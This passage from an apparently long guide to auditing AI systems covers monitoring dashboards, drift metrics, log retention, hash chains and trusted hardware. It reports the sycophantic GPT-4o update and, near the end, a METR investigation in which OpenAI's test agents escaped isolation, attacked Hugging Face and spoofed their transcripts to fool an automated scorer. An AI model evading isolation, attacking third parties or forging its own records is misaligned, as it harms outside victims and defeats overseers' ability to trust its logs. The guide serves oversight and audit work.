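| Sampling | Software picks 10% for checking | Rare cases may fall outside the sample |
| Classifier | A model flags 60 of the 40,000 as unsuitable advice | It misses some cases and flags harmless ones |
| Aggregation | The dashboard divides 60 by 40,000 | An average hides differences between days, users and versions |
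| Threshold | The light turns red at 0.5% | Someone may have raised the level to keep the light green |
| Alert | None in May | Staff may have muted alerts or sent them to an unread mailbox |
| Human decision | A risk manager sees the figure and does nothing | Nobody writes down the reason |

The monthly average could hide the problem in the mortgage case. From 12 to 15 May, a quarter of users received the prompt template with the 80-word limit. If traffic was steady, about 1,070 of the 40,000 sampled conversations used that template. If the classifier flagged 2% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it would flag about 60 in all, which gives the 0.15% on the dashboard. The rate for the new template would be four times the alarm level, but the monthly average would stay well below it.

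A screenshot of the dashboard is weak evidence because it shows one chart at one moment, for dates and users that somebody selected. The auditor cannot recalculate the figure from it or tell whether the classifier was running all month. Some dashboards also recalculate past months when engineers change a metric's definition, so even the bank might not be able to reproduce the chart later.

An accurate figure can still be ambiguous. Ojewale and colleagues describe a second hypothetical system, NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries for doctors. After follow-up care is delayed for several patients, investigators want to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with minimal edits. A high rate could mean that the drafts were good or that doctors had stopped checking them. The investigators would have to compare drafts with patients' charts to find out which.

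### Records to request

Instead of screenshots, the auditor should ask for:

- a raw extract of logged events for a period the auditor chooses, with the time, channel and template version of each conversation
- the definition of each metric, including the sampling rule and classifier version, with the dates of any changes
- the history of alarm levels, with the person who made each change and the reason
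- every alert, including muted ones, with the time someone opened it and what they decided
- the periods when logging, sampling or classification was down

The auditor can recalculate the 0.15% from the extract and then split it by day, channel and template. A different result may only mean that the bank defines a conversation differently, so the auditor also needs the bank's definitions. To test the whole alert process, the auditor can submit a conversation that should trigger an alert and see who responds and how quickly.

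If the classifier fails for three days and the dashboard plots the missing data as zero, the outage looks like a period without problems. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the audit trail record each recurring check as an event, and they suggest that an industry could require drift checks at fixed intervals. A missed check would then leave a visible gap in the trail.

Good monitoring records help an auditor judge whether the bank would notice a successful attack. They are less useful for judging how often attacks succeed, a limitation Gomez and colleagues point out in audits of the systems around a model. The auditor therefore still needs red-teaming results.

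### Measuring drift

Monitoring software also looks for drift, such as a change in what customers ask about. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current share of each category with its share in an earlier reference period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of category i in the reference period, aᵢ is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. In this example, the bank sorts BankGPT's conversations into three topics.

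| Topic | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Changing an existing mortgage | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Difficulty with repayments | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Operators often use 0.1 as the lowest alarm level, so this change would not trigger an alert. Yet the share of conversations about repayment difficulties has grown by half, and bad advice could be especially harmful to those customers. The 0.1 level is a rule of thumb and is the same whichever category changes.

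The index is even less sensitive to rare categories. If questions about hiding debts rose from 0.1% to 1% of conversations and all others fell from 99.9% to 99%, the PSI would be only 0.02. An operator that cares about a rare category should therefore track its share separately.

The PSI also depends on the reference period. Suppose the shift in the table took five months, with two percentage points moving from the first topic to the third each month. If the bank compared each month with the one before, the PSI would never exceed 0.003. Only a comparison with a fixed earlier period would give 0.063.

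Small samples can produce false alarms. Even if customers' interests have not changed, the population stability index (PSI) for samples of n and m conversations sorted into k categories averages about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten topics and 200 conversations in each sample, that is 0.09, almost the alarm level. The auditor should ask for the categories, reference period and sample sizes along with the index.

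A stable PSI shows only that customers ask about similar things in similar proportions. The answers could have become worse in the meantime.

### Alerts about rare events

Harmful conversations may be so rare that most alerts are false. Take 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

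90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The number of flags is a poor measure of harm. If harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200, the number of flags would rise from about 10,090 to 10,180, an increase of less than 1%, which would be hard to see on a chart.

Reviewers are also unlikely to find the real cases unless they read most of the flags. A random sample of 100 flags would have about a 41% chance of containing no real case. Staff who keep finding nothing may start closing alerts without reading them, so the auditor should check how long each alert stayed open and read some that staff dismissed.

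Suppose the bank responds by raising the score at which the classifier flags a conversation.

| Result | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 40 |

The dashboard would show almost 90% fewer flagged conversations, although the number of harmful ones had not changed and the bank was now missing four times as many. Changing the threshold might still be sensible if reviewers could not handle 10,000 flags. The auditor needs the threshold history to tell such a change from a real fall in harmful conversations.

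Missed cases are hard to count because they are rare among unflagged conversations. At the original setting, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.01 harmful ones on average. A better method is to run known harmful conversations through the classifier and count how many it catches, though this works only if those conversations resemble what real users write. Customer complaints provide an independent check.

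Log sampling makes rare events even harder to find. If the bank kept a random 1% of the 10 million conversations, it would keep on average one of the 100 harmful ones, with a 37% chance of keeping none. Such a sample is adequate for measuring common topics, but it would probably not include the conversation behind a particular complaint.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version's responses were too sycophantic, meaning that they were aimed at pleasing users, even by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

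| Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI weighed the favourable figures against the testers' unease and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

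The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy because it used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A model trained to win users' approval can be expected to do well on a test of that approval, so the good result added little independent evidence. An auditor should ask whether any figure on a dashboard was also a training target.

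OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. So a complaint from that weekend could be about the new model with either system prompt, and one from Monday could be about either model. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it acknowledges that its release notes included too little information about the changes.

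OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. To check this, an auditor would need the testers' original comments and the approval record explaining how managers weighed them. OpenAI's account does not give the number of testers who had doubts or the examples that worried them. If a company keeps only the scores, a later auditor will not be able to see that testers had doubts.

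### Incident records and near misses

An incident record should let someone who was not there follow what happened from detection to remedy. Ojewale and colleagues would include when staff detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up work they agreed. An invented record for the mortgage case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
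| Event | 14 May: BankGPT recommends an unsuitable mortgage |
| Detection | 9 September: a branch loan officer escalates the complaint |
| Assessment | Risk duty manager; high severity, other customers possibly affected |
| Evidence consulted | Rollout log, template history, underwriter's notes; conversation no longer available |
| Decision | No rollback, because the bank replaced the template on 15 May; search for other affected customers |
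| Follow-up | Test every new template for suitable advice; named owner, due 31 October |

In a near miss, something goes wrong but causes no harm, either by luck or because a control stops it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors study attacks that a company detected and blocked, to learn how attackers behave and how well the controls work. Near misses are usually more common than incidents, so they can reveal a weakness earlier.

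The bank may have overlooked such a warning. It removed the word limit on 15 May because short answers had left out affordability warnings, so somebody had noticed the fault by then. If that person had opened an incident record, the bank could have searched for the customers given short answers and saved their conversations almost four months before the complaint.

The auditor should compare the incident list with other signs of trouble, such as rollbacks, emergency fixes, complaints and serious alerts. If an event appears only in those records, it may have been too minor to list, or staff may have fixed it without reporting it. A low number of incidents can mean that staff rarely report them, so it is not reassuring by itself. The auditor should also check that the promised follow-up happened, because an incident can be marked "closed" without any change to the system.

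The conversation missing from the bank's record is similar to a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, in which data was purged before an investigation. They rate it as medium risk because investigators cannot establish the root cause and the incident is more likely to happen again. They recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days.

With a 90-day retention period, the bank would have deleted the mortgage customer's conversation on 12 August, four weeks before the complaint reached the risk team. The retention period should reflect how long it takes to discover a fault, as well as any legal minimum.

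### Retention and privacy

Longer retention helps investigators but puts customers' privacy at risk, because the longer the bank keeps their conversations, the more a leak would expose.

A supplier may keep much less than its customers assume. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), as updated that October, the company removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Some business customers have a zero-retention contract, under which OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs.

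If the bank's base model came from OpenAI, neither arrangement would leave a copy of the May conversation for investigators in September. Zero retention can still be a sensible choice for a bank, because it keeps customers' data out of another company's logs. But the bank then has to store the conversations itself so that courts and auditors can examine them later.

### Court orders on ChatGPT logs

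The conflict between evidence and privacy reached a US federal court in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

The order applied to consumer accounts, the Team subscription and the ordinary API, including chats that users had deleted. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or zero-retention customers. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The company stored the data separately, limited access to a small legal and security team, and audited that team's activity.

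Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in force in June 2025. Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Auditors face the same difficulty, because the surviving conversations may differ systematically from those users deleted.

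OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Under an agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the company still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep the outputs of agreed accounts.

OpenAI proposed searching its logs for relevant conversations itself, but Wang ordered it to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was a small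 part of the total. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) sets out their allegations, which are not findings by the court. Several concern problems that could also arise in an audit:

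- **Searchability.** OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The plaintiffs say that compression made tens of billions of logs unsearchable.
- **Substitution.** OpenAI replaced over a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The plaintiffs say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved material from the web.
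- **Redaction.** An AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the first version of the sample. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.
- **Definitions.** OpenAI told the plaintiffs that it had no "documentation detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs".
- **Inventory.** After resisting a request for a set of 78 million conversations, OpenAI said in May 2026 that the set had been available on the plaintiffs' inspection machine for over a year.

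OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order for the 20 million logs and protected users by removing personal details and restricting access. It also rejects an earlier accusation that it destroyed data in 2024. It says that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to repeat its searches.

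Before the main work starts, the auditor should obtain a list of all log stores with a description of their fields, and ask staff to retrieve one old conversation as a trial. Redacting a small batch would show whether the text is still usable. The auditor should also choose the sample and list any missing conversations as missing rather than replace them, because replacements could hide a pattern in what the company deleted.

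### Partial remedies

An operator can protect most users' privacy by keeping only flagged sessions for longer, but it then loses whatever its classifier does not flag. In the rare-event example, the bank would keep 90 harmful conversations along with about 10,000 harmless ones, and delete the other ten harmful ones. It would also lose conversations like the mortgage customer's if the advice looked reasonable enough that the classifier did not flag it.

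A small random sample, kept for the same period, would help correct this by letting an auditor estimate how often common faults occur among all users, including those the classifier missed. The sample would probably not contain the conversation behind a particular complaint, so the bank also needs a rule that suspends deletion as soon as someone complains or opens an incident or near-miss record.

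Hashes can still be useful after the conversation has been deleted. The open-source program by Ojewale and colleagues logs a hash of each request and response. If a customer had saved an exact electronic copy of the assistant's answer, the bank could confirm that it was genuine by comparing its hash with the logged one, even after deleting its own copy. A hash does not make the text completely private, because someone could guess a short or predictable answer and check whether its hash matched. The bank should therefore restrict access to the hashes too, and log who consults them.

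## Testing whether the records are complete and unaltered

A logged hash can confirm a customer's copy of an answer only if nobody has altered the log. The same condition applies to every record an auditor relies on, from the committee's approval to the list of template versions. The auditor also has to establish whether any records are missing and whether each record was true when it was written. These questions need different tests, because an unaltered log can still omit an important release, and false statements can appear even in a complete one.

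### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry conflicts with the later ones. The open-source program by Ojewale and colleagues calculates the hash of entry i as

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. The following chain covers three events in the mortgage case. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

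| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 May: version 14 passes its evaluation | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 4 May: committee approves version 14 for 10% of web users | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 9 May: engineer extends the release to half of all users | 7c09 | e2b6 |

After the complaint, someone changes entry 2 to "half of all users" so that the extension looks authorised. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets d83a, which does not match the stored 7c09. If the person also replaced the stored hash with d83a, entry 3 would still record 7c09 as the previous hash.

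Checking a chain is fast enough that an auditor can cover the whole log. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports 2,000 trials in which entries were edited, reordered, deleted or inserted, and the check detected every change. Recording an entry took about 22 millionths of a second, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

In those trials, nobody repaired the chain after tampering with it. Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 2, copy its new hash into entry 3 and recalculate entry 3's hash, and the forged chain will then pass the check. Nakrani acknowledges this limit.

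Removing the newest entries is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the extension disappears from the record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain chain exposed them at every position except the very end. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has shortened the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows the correct latest hash from another source.

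### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The bank can close this gap by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control, who does not need to see the entries. If the auditor had received e2b6 on 9 May, neither the forged chain, which ends in 51fe, nor the shortened one, which ends in 7c09, would match it. But if the bank sends its first hash only after the complaint, that hash cannot reveal earlier changes.

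An outside copy also stops a company from showing two auditors different versions of its log, even when both versions are valid chains. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the set-up with an outside reference detected such a fork, and it did so at all ten positions tried.

Their system publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. To save money, it combines the hashes of 100 events into one with a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until one remains. The researchers projected a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the system logged one event a second, up to 100 seconds of entries would be unprotected at any time. Publishing after every ten events would cut this to ten seconds but raise the low-cost network's fee to $22.95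 per 100,000 events.

The bank probably does not need a blockchain, because it can agree with its auditor in advance on who will hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler in that situation, though they did not test these alternatives. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party.

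Merkle trees also let an auditor confirm that one entry belongs to a log without receiving the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 KB. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure to prove that a log has not forked.

### Signatures, timestamps and protected storage

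Other safeguards can support a hash chain, but each proves something different.

| Safeguard | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the signing key signed this exact text | The signer may have signed a false statement or a rewritten log |
| External timestamp | This exact text existed by the stated time | The text may be false, and other versions may exist |
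| Write-once storage | Nobody overwrote or deleted the stored copy during the retention period | Some events may never have reached the storage |
| Attested hardware | A protected processor ran particular code on particular data | The company may have run other tests elsewhere |

The auditor should find out who controls each safeguard. A signature provides little protection against a manager who can use the signing key, and write-once storage provides little if an administrator can shorten the retention period or redirect new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

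Trusted execution environments, which can identify the model behind an interface, can also produce trustworthy test records. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load the model, test code and test data into the protected part of a processor. The hardware then signs a statement that links the hashes of all three to the result. The company and the auditor can keep their files secret from each other, and neither can change the result without invalidating the signature.

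The prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to fit into the protected memory. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The prototype was also about 110 times slower than the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of ordinary processing.

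Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used such a graphics processor in *PAL\*M* and measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Their system can attest to fine-tuning, quantisation and chat sessions as well as tests. Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the system hashes each item as the training program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. An auditor could use this record to confirm which dataset a training run used, even if the company's experiment tracker listed the version only as "latest".

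*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware design, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. Physical attacks have weakened that trust. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and takes over the operating system's kernel. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from three chipmakers. A company that runs its own servers has the access this attack requires. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, so an auditor who suspects deliberate fraud should ask who can physically reach the machines.

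### Looking for missing records

None of these safeguards can reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an AI system's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails to outsiders, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four. The system may have sent the fourth email by a route its log does not cover, the entry may have been lost, or an employee may have sent the email from the system's account.

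Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. Logs that an AI agent can write to are therefore not independent evidence of its conduct.

The auditor finds missing records by starting from the live system, as with unapproved releases. At the bank, the auditor checks whether every model, template and filter on the production servers has a recorded release and approval.

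The auditor then works from the records to the live system to check that recorded events happened. The bank logged the withdrawal of template pt-32 on 15 May. The auditor should look for that change on every server that used the template, because one might have missed the update and continued to give short answers. For a recorded safety test, the auditor should find the stored outputs and the computing job that produced them.

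When a record is missing, the auditor has to check whether the log that should hold it is complete before concluding that someone broke the rules. If the approval log is complete and has no entry for a release, nobody approved the release in the required way. If the bank lost that day's approval log when it moved to a new system, the auditor can't tell whether anyone did. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

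### Independent totals

The best sources for comparison are those the audited team cannot edit. They often exist for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

| Independent source | Records to compare | What a gap might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier's invoice | Log of requests to the model | Logging failed, or an unlisted product uses the model |
| Cloud provider's record of computing time | List of training runs and tests | Staff ran experiments they did not record |
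| Customer complaints | Incident list | Staff resolved problems without reporting them |
| Server access logs | List of approved changes | Someone changed a setting by hand |

Suppose the bank rents its model and the supplier bills the bank for 1,250,000 requests in May, but the bank's log contains only 1,200,000. Staff tests account for 38,000 of the difference and automatic retries for 9,000. If most of the remaining 3,000 fall on one afternoon, logging probably failed for a few hours. If they are spread evenly over the month, the bank may not have been monitoring a small channel. The auditor should get the invoice directly from the supplier, because the bank could alter its own copy.

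Computing time can reveal training runs that a team discarded. If the bank rented 10,000 processor hours and its records account for 9,200, the other 800 could cover two more 400-hour fine-tuning runs. The team may have left out two versions that failed their safety tests, or the machines may have stood idle. The auditor can ask for the provider's usage data for those hours to see which explanation is more likely.

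Accounting for computing use is much harder at the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to need it for the highest levels of assurance, but to take claims about computing use largely on trust at lower levels. They also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, who may know about systems missing from the records.

Totals are too coarse to reveal a single missing conversation. To test logging, the auditor can send a few dozen distinctive questions through each channel, including at busy times, then look for them in the log. The staff who maintain the log should not know which questions to expect.

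### Sampling changes

A bank may make hundreds of changes a year to its models, prompts and settings, so auditors usually check a sample. They should draw it at random from a list of changes that they have already tested for completeness. They should also decide beforehand what counts as a fault, such as a missing approval, an approval dated after the release or a test of the wrong version.

If an auditor checks 59 changes and finds no faults, the result supports a fault rate below 5% at 95% confidence. If 5% of changes had faults, the chance of finding none in 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The same calculation applies to a red-teaming campaign with no successes. Supporting a lower fault rate or a higher confidence level requires a larger sample.

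| Fault rate to rule out | Changes to check, with no fault found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the auditor finds one fault in 59 changes, the upper bound on the fault rate rises to about 7.8%. To support a rate below 5% despite one fault, the auditor would have had to plan a sample of 93. An auditor who keeps adding changes to the sample until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence.

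These figures assume a large number of changes. If the bank made only 80 changes in the period, a random sample of 42 with no faults would be enough, because it covers more than half of them.

A rate below 5% may still be too high. Among 400 changes, it would allow up to 19 faulty ones, any of which could have caused the bad mortgage advice. Emergency fixes and changes to safety filters are riskier than routine updates, so the auditor should check all of them if possible and sample the rest. A single sample drawn from all the changes could miss the few that matter most.

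### Whether a record was true when written

A record may be inaccurate from the start because its writer made a mistake, misunderstood an event or lied. Auditors can compare it with what the people involved remember. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff in several departments to learn how they make decisions in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of the Boeing 737 MAX that found staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

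Interviews work best when the auditor asks for an account before showing the document. In the mortgage case, the auditor could ask Brandt, who reviewed template pt-32, what the review covered and which tests seemed sufficient. The auditor could put the same questions separately to Lind, who wrote the template. If both remember a discussion of affordability warnings that is missing from the log, the auditor can look for a message or calendar entry from that day.

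Interviews should lead to other evidence where possible. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided written answers, interviews and responses to a structured checklist. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR could then judge where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

Zhao distinguishes a click in a program's own window from an approval that a separate system records under the approver's login, with details of the exact action. The second is better evidence that the person authorised that action, though neither shows what the person understood. For the bank, a good approval record would include the hash of the template, so that nobody could later apply the approval to different wording.

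Repeating a random sample of tests can reveal invented or selectively reported results, but it cannot show that a test measured the right thing.

Zhao describes a benchmark for tools that detect AI agents with more permissions than they need. A rerun reproduced the published output exactly. One detection method had an overall score of 0.654 out of 1, but flagging every agent scored 0.601. On one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of items in a file scored a perfect 1. The recorded figures were accurate, but someone who read only the overall score could easily have overestimated the method. The auditor should therefore check what a trivial method would score on the same test.

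### Documents written after the event

Companies often write documents after the event for good reasons. An incident report has to come after the incident, and a team may need to reconstruct a decision that it forgot to record. Such a document should give its sources and the date it was written. It is then an honest account based on memory and surviving evidence, although weaker than a record made at the time.

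Someone may present a document as older than it is. The auditor should be suspicious if a risk assessment dated 10 May mentions customers who received no affordability warning, when the bank discovered that problem on 15 May. The auditor should also be suspicious if twelve monthly reviews have identical wording and staff created all the files in the week before the audit.

File dates can be misleading. Moving a genuine file to a new system may give it a recent creation date, and a person can deliberately set a false one. The auditor should look for earlier drafts, email attachments and backups before drawing a conclusion. An external timestamp is stronger evidence. If the bank had lodged the document's hash externally on 10 May, the auditor would know that this exact text existed by then.

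If the person who backdated a document also maintains the approval log, the auditor should test more of the log's entries and rely less on that person's statements.

### Documents generated by AI

Staff can now use a language model to write a risk assessment, test report or set of minutes in seconds. This may be sensible if the model works from real records and a person checks the result, but a model can also write a detailed and plausible account of a test that nobody ran. Auditors used to have some reason to treat specific detail as a sign that work had been done, because inventing it took effort, but language models have made that sign much less useful.

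The auditor should ask which records the model received, what instructions it followed, which version produced the text, and who checked it. A draft with the reviewer's corrections is good evidence that someone read it. The auditor can then pick several facts from the document and trace each to its source. If the assessment states that template pt-31 passed 196 of 200 suitability cases, the test log should contain 200 outputs, 196 of them passes.

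Trying to detect machine-written text is of limited use, because a person can write a false report and a model can summarise a real test accurately. The auditor should not count generated documents as separate evidence if they came from the same source. A risk assessment, a board paper and a model card may agree only because a model wrote all three from one set of notes.

AI can generate convincing screenshots and log extracts. The auditor should therefore watch an administrator run the query on the original system, or run it themselves with a read-only account, rather than accept files by email. The auditor can then hash the extract immediately to make any later change detectable.

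### Access to sensitive records

These tests often require material that could harm customers or help attackers if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues recommend giving each auditor only the access their role requires.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | General auditors read policies and minutes; technical specialists see weights, attack logs and security records | No single auditor may see how the pieces fit together |
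| Clean room | Auditors work on a separate network with copying, external drives and screen capture disabled | They may be unable to use their own tools or keep evidence |
| Time-limited session | Access ends after a fixed period | Follow-up questions may come too late |
| Rate limit | Auditors can send only a certain number of requests | The sample may be too small to reveal rare failures |

Gomez and colleagues would have auditors examine the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys for model weights, in a secure facility at the company's headquarters. The bank could use simpler arrangements for most of its records. An auditor could read redacted conversations at the office and see the full versions only when the redactions hide something important.

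Companies can also disclose individual log entries. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts every entry with its own key. If an auditor investigates three events out of a thousand, the company hands over three keys, and the auditor can check that the decrypted text matches the hashes lodged earlier. The auditor should choose the entries, since the company could otherwise release only harmless ones. The method offers less protection if the company has to surrender the key for a whole batch, because anyone with that key can derive all the individual keys.

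Access limits can determine what an auditor is able to conclude. A limit of 300 requests, for example, is far too low to check a claim about failures that occur once in 10,000 requests. The auditor would need a higher limit or the company's complete test logs. The parties should agree on access before signing the contract.

Whether to monitor the auditors is harder to resolve. Gomez and colleagues want clean rooms to log everything auditors do, to detect theft. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to prevent the company from observing or influencing tests, because a company that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them. Both concerns are reasonable. A third party could hold the activity log and release it to the company only if there were signs of a leak, or the company could receive the log after the audit, with the test questions removed.

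Software that runs evaluations inside protected graphics processors may eventually protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but so far only on small systems that are not in production use. Secure access also adds to the price of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the first of their four assurance levels could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more.

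Auditors who cannot take files out of a clean room should still be allowed to keep a list of the files' hashes. If a regulator or court later questions a finding, the company can produce the files again and the auditors can use the hashes to confirm that they are the same ones.

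## What audits and reviews have found

Auditors of the leading AI companies have had only the access each company agreed to give. Some of the most detailed public accounts of that access come from METR. In 2026 it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and assessed how four companies used AI internally.

### Transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

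In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, the system they used to download software packages. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

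| Record | What the investigators received | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board | 1.2 million entries, containing more than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Times | Approximate start and end of each transcript | The time of each action |
| OpenAI's systems | Copies of data on request | Direct access |
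| Main model involved | Transcripts of its past runs | Any means of running it again |

OpenAI selected the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. These transcripts help investigators follow the attack, but they cannot show what share of the agents took part, because agents that did not would rarely appear in them. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and pointed out that it was incomplete, the company invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first batch.

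The investigators tested the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the set's transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The set contained only a little over 90% of that activity, because most of the transcripts were missing some actions. Some actions were lost when an agent's container (the closed environment it ran in) reset and wiped the latest part of the transcript. The bank could test its own logs the same way, by tracing a random sample of customer complaints back to stored conversations. The method finds only what left a trace in the record being sampled, so it could not reveal agents that had communicated solely by other routes, such as files on an outside service.

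OpenAI told the investigators that it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, so they developed a way to display one command while running another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but their search had missed some known cases, and a more skilful forgery might have been undetectable. METR considered large-scale forgery unlikely, partly because it would have expected to find some attempts that were more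 sophisticated than these tests but still detectable.

The message board had a similar weakness, because agents could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that ran Artifactory. The investigators saw agents try and fail to change messages earlier, but had no transcripts from the later period. If OpenAI had lodged a hash of the board with an outsider on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, an auditor could have checked whether anyone later changed the messages posted by then.

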